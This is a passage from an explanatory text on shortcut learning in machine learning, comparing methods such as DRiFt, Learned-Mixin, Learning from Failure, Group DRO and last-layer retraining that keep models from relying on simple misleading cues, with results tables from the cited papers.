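For text, the partner can be a bag-of-words model. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) used one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The man hit a dog" and "The dog hit a man" contain the same words, and models often conclude that one follows from the other. The partner represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), so it can't tell these two apart. It still labelled 81.2% of the pairs in one standard dataset correctly and 66.1% in another, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

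Their method, DRiFt, doesn't measure dependence. It trains the partner first and freezes it, then trains the main model on the sum of the two models' scores. With two labels, the pull of an example on the main model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m_{\text{partner}}+m_{\text{main}}}}$$

where the two $m$ are the margins that each model contributes. At the start of training, $m_{\text{main}}$ is about 0. If the partner already classifies an example correctly with a margin of 5, the pull is 0.007, so the main model learns almost nothing from it. If the partner is wrong by the same margin, the pull is 0.993. The method puts gradient starvation to use, because the partner takes up the training signal for the simple cue and leaves the rest to the main model. For predictions on new text, the developer uses the main model alone.

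The partner model also absorbs some of the training signal from words that matter, which leaves less for the main model to learn from. DRiFt improved accuracy on sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on simple cues, but lowered it somewhat on ordinary test pairs. Deleting every training example that the partner gets right lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs much more.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed the same basic method at about the same time and found a case where it overcorrects. Adding the scores is justified if, for a given label, the partner's cue is independent of the rest of the input. To break this assumption, they added a marker to each sentence pair that usually indicated one of the three labels, and a second marker that showed whether the first was reliable. The partner saw only the first marker. Where that marker was random,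 the main model learned to cancel the partner's contribution by lowering its own score for the indicated label. When used without the partner, it then gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give 33%.

Their solution, Learned-Mixin, multiplies the partner's scores by a number that the main model calculates for each input. This raised the probability to 34.5%. However, the main model can also set that number to zero for every input and learn the simple cue itself. A further penalty discourages this, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose its strength using the test set, so the results for that version are optimistic. When Bahng and colleagues tried the method on the coloured digits, the model got at most 33.6% of the images with the usual colours right. It seems to have learned to avoid answering with the digit that the colour indicated.

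*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) allows any weak model with ordinary training to be the partner, so the developer doesn't have to name the unwanted cue or design a partner for it. The main model learns from the weak model's mistakes through the same combination of scores. However, the developer has to assume that the weak model will learn the unwanted cue.

### Giving exceptions more weight

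*Learning from Failure*, by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), makes a similar assumption about time. If the unwanted cue is easier to learn, a network will learn it first, and the examples that the network still gets wrong are probably exceptions. The method trains two networks of the same design together. The partner uses the loss

$$\frac{1-s^q}{q}$$

where $s$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by $s^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $s = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, but one with $s = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The partner therefore concentrates on examples it already gets right, which reinforces the first cue it finds.

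The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but with each example weighted by

$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{partner}}}{\ell_{\text{partner}}+\ell_{\text{main}}}$$

where the two $\ell$ are the networks' cross-entropy losses. If the main network's loss is 1, an exception with a partner loss of 4 gets a weight of 0.8, and an ordinary example with a partner loss of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.05.

The experimenters tested this on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs in which the type of image corruption usually indicated the class. In the test images, every combination of the two cues was equally common. Group DRO, the comparison method in the table, has access to labels for the simple cue:

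| Share of exceptions | Digits: standard | Learning from Failure | Group DRO | Photographs: standard | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

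(Results on these digits can't be compared with those on Biased MNIST, because the colours and networks differ.) The method needed the partner's special loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, the partner also learned many of the exceptions, so the exceptions lost their extra weight. Accuracy on the digits with 1% exceptions was then 49.9%, no better than with standard training.

Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions. The training photographs showed each action in its typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photographs showed it in other settings. Test accuracy was 51.9% with standard training, 59.7% with ReBias and 63.0% with Learning from Failure.

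The method can do harm if the wanted cue is the easier one. When the experimenters made colour the label and the digit's shape the misleading cue, standard training scored 99.97%, so there was nothing to correct. A partner would learn colour first, and the weights would push the main network away from the right answer. The developer therefore has to know that the unwanted cue is easier. Wrong labels can also do harm, because the method treats mislabelled images as exceptions.

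*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) finds exceptions by collecting the training examples that a network gets right at some point and later gets wrong. It then trains BERT and a similar pretrained language model further on those examples, which makes both more robust on three difficult test sets.

If the developer has labels for both the class and the simple cue, there is no need to guess. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training data into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

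$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps a weight for every group of training examples and raises the weights of groups with high losses. It needs strong weight decay or early stopping to keep a large network from memorising the examples where the simple cue fails.

All weighting methods need some training examples that are exceptions to the simple cue. Clark and colleagues built a dataset in which a marker ruled out one of three labels but didn't help to choose between the other two. The partner model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting did poorly. Adding the partner's scores still worked, because this method doesn't require the partner to do worse on some examples than on others.

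### Retraining only the last layer

The Waterbirds network that could classify birds on grey backgrounds had encoded the complex cue, but the cue had too little influence on its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues based a method, Deep Feature Reweighting, on this finding. They train a network in the standard way, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every group. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's existing features, so training it takes minutes even for ImageNet.

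In the following comparison, each cell gives worst-group accuracy. The balanced dataset came from the validation data, which has group labels:

| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | nothing | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Training on a balanced subset | training, tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not given |
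| Group DRO | training, tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | retraining, tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong. Last-layer retraining matched Group DRO on most of these datasets, which suggests that standard training had already produced most of the features these tasks need. As with spectral decoupling, the gain on CelebA is partly due to a weakly tuned baseline. Retraining also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

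The balanced images should be ones the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked much worse, probably because the network had memorised the exceptions among them. Its features may make those exceptions easy to classify for reasons that don't apply to new images.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network has already encoded, and these may not be enough when the simple cue always agrees with the label. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

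### Training several models that must differ

When a developer knows nothing about the cues and has no exceptions, one option is to train several models that use different cues and choose among them afterwards. Separately trained networks tend to choose the same simple cue, so something has to force them apart. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, do this through the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient at an image, $\nabla_x f(x)$, lists how much its output would change with each pixel. For every pair of models, the method adds a penalty

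$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. If one model is sensitive to the background and another to the object, their gradients involve different pixels and the penalty is zero.

Two models can also avoid the penalty by relying on different pixels of the same digit, and they did so when it was the only penalty. Real digits don't vary one pixel at a time, so the method adds a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in real images. A generative model learns how real images vary, and the method projects each input gradient onto those kinds of variation. The second penalty is the squared distance between the gradient and its projection.

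The test images were collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. In training, all four always agreed with the label. There were four test sets, and in each of them only one picture determined the label while the other three were random:

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
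| Gradient penalty alone, 8 models | 99.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Gradient penalty alone, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Full method | 99.9% | 92.3% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Training on the test conditions | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The full method comes very close to the practical upper limit in the last row. It adds two stages after the penalties. First, each model trains further on only the parts of the image that most affect its predictions. Then new models combine the parts used by the best earlier models.

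But each figure is the accuracy of whichever model did best on that test set, so choosing the model required labelled test data. The generative model had also been given unlabelled test collages, in which the four pictures varied independently. The result shows that the method can find all four cues, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

Teney and colleagues also tried the method on the Camelyon17 dataset, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. They froze a network that had been trained in the standard way and trained 12 linear classifiers on its features. The best classifier reached 82.5% on the new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for a standard one. As with last-layer retraining, the network had encoded useful features that its last layer made little use of.

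The best classifier for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another, but a small labelled sample might be enough to choose one. In a few further experiments, accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the whole test set.

### When two cues always agree

Suppose every training image contains a digit and a photograph, and each always agrees with the label. One developer wants a model that recognises the digits, and another wants one that recognises the photographs. They have the same training data, so a method that uses nothing else gives both the same model. If there are two possible labels, and the digit and the photograph in a test image disagree, the model's answer is right for one developer and wrong for the other. Its accuracies on the two tasks therefore add up to 100% on these images, so no training method can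 raise both above 50%.

The same reasoning limits how well a single model can do on the collages. When the four pictures vary independently, a model that always gave the answer supported by most of them would agree with 2.75 of the four on average, so no single model can average more than 68.75% over the four test sets. Standard training averaged 62.5%. The full method averaged 85.4%, which was possible only because it used a different model for each test set.

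Adding more data of the same kind or using a larger network doesn't establish which cue the developer wants the model to use. Pretraining may change which cue the model relies on, but it can't establish which one is wanted either. That information has to come from another source, such as training examples in which the simple cue gives the wrong answer, a second model designed to capture the unwanted cue, or a few labelled images from the conditions in which the model will work.

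Ignoring a complex cue that predicts *better* is a different problem. Unlike the collage data, the training data in the slab experiments with a noisy linear cue showed that the complex cue, the slabs, was more reliable. The networks failed to use this information, and better training could fix that without any outside help.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found evidence that real training data often leaves this kind of choice open. In systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, models trained with the same procedure did equally well in ordinary tests but behaved differently in stress tests. If the stress tests had simply been harder, all the models should have got worse in much the same way.

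### How do the methods compare when exceptions are scarce?

Most of the results above come from papers that introduced a method, and many of those papers used validation data with plenty of exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods under harsher conditions. Most of its datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group.

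Three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions were tested alongside last-layer retraining and Group DRO. RR-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the simple cue, and penalises sensitivity to it. P-ClArC removes that direction instead. CFKD alters images until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, creating an exception to the link between the simple cue and the label.

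The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups for some of the datasets:

| Wanted cue, simple cue | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Hair colour, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
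| Tumour, colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour, colour cast (one rare group) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD had the best average in six of nine comparisons, but it had an advantage over the other methods. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, and it supplied the information that the training data lacked. This is why CFKD can work even without any exceptions. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so these comparisons are not an independent test of it.

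Last-layer retraining and group DRO were both tested at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on just 32 images that the network had already trained on. On a medical dataset of follicle images, where last-layer retraining had 372 images, it raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO started from networks that were already biased, though developers normally use it from the beginning of training.

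With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of settings depended partly on luck. Some methods even did better when the experimenters replaced the true group labels with less accurate ones from an automatic tool, which groups images by which parts influenced the network. The tool worked well when the simple cue was background brightness, but gave no usable labels when the cue was gender.

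*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that try to separate the wanted cue from the shortcut inside the network. In one test on handwritten digits, the shortcut was writing style. The methods improved on standard training by only 1 to 3 percentage points when the test images resembled the training images. The gains were between 3% and about 10% when the relation between digit and writing style was reversed. One of the two best methods on the reversed images combined a penalty on statistical dependence with rebalanced training data.
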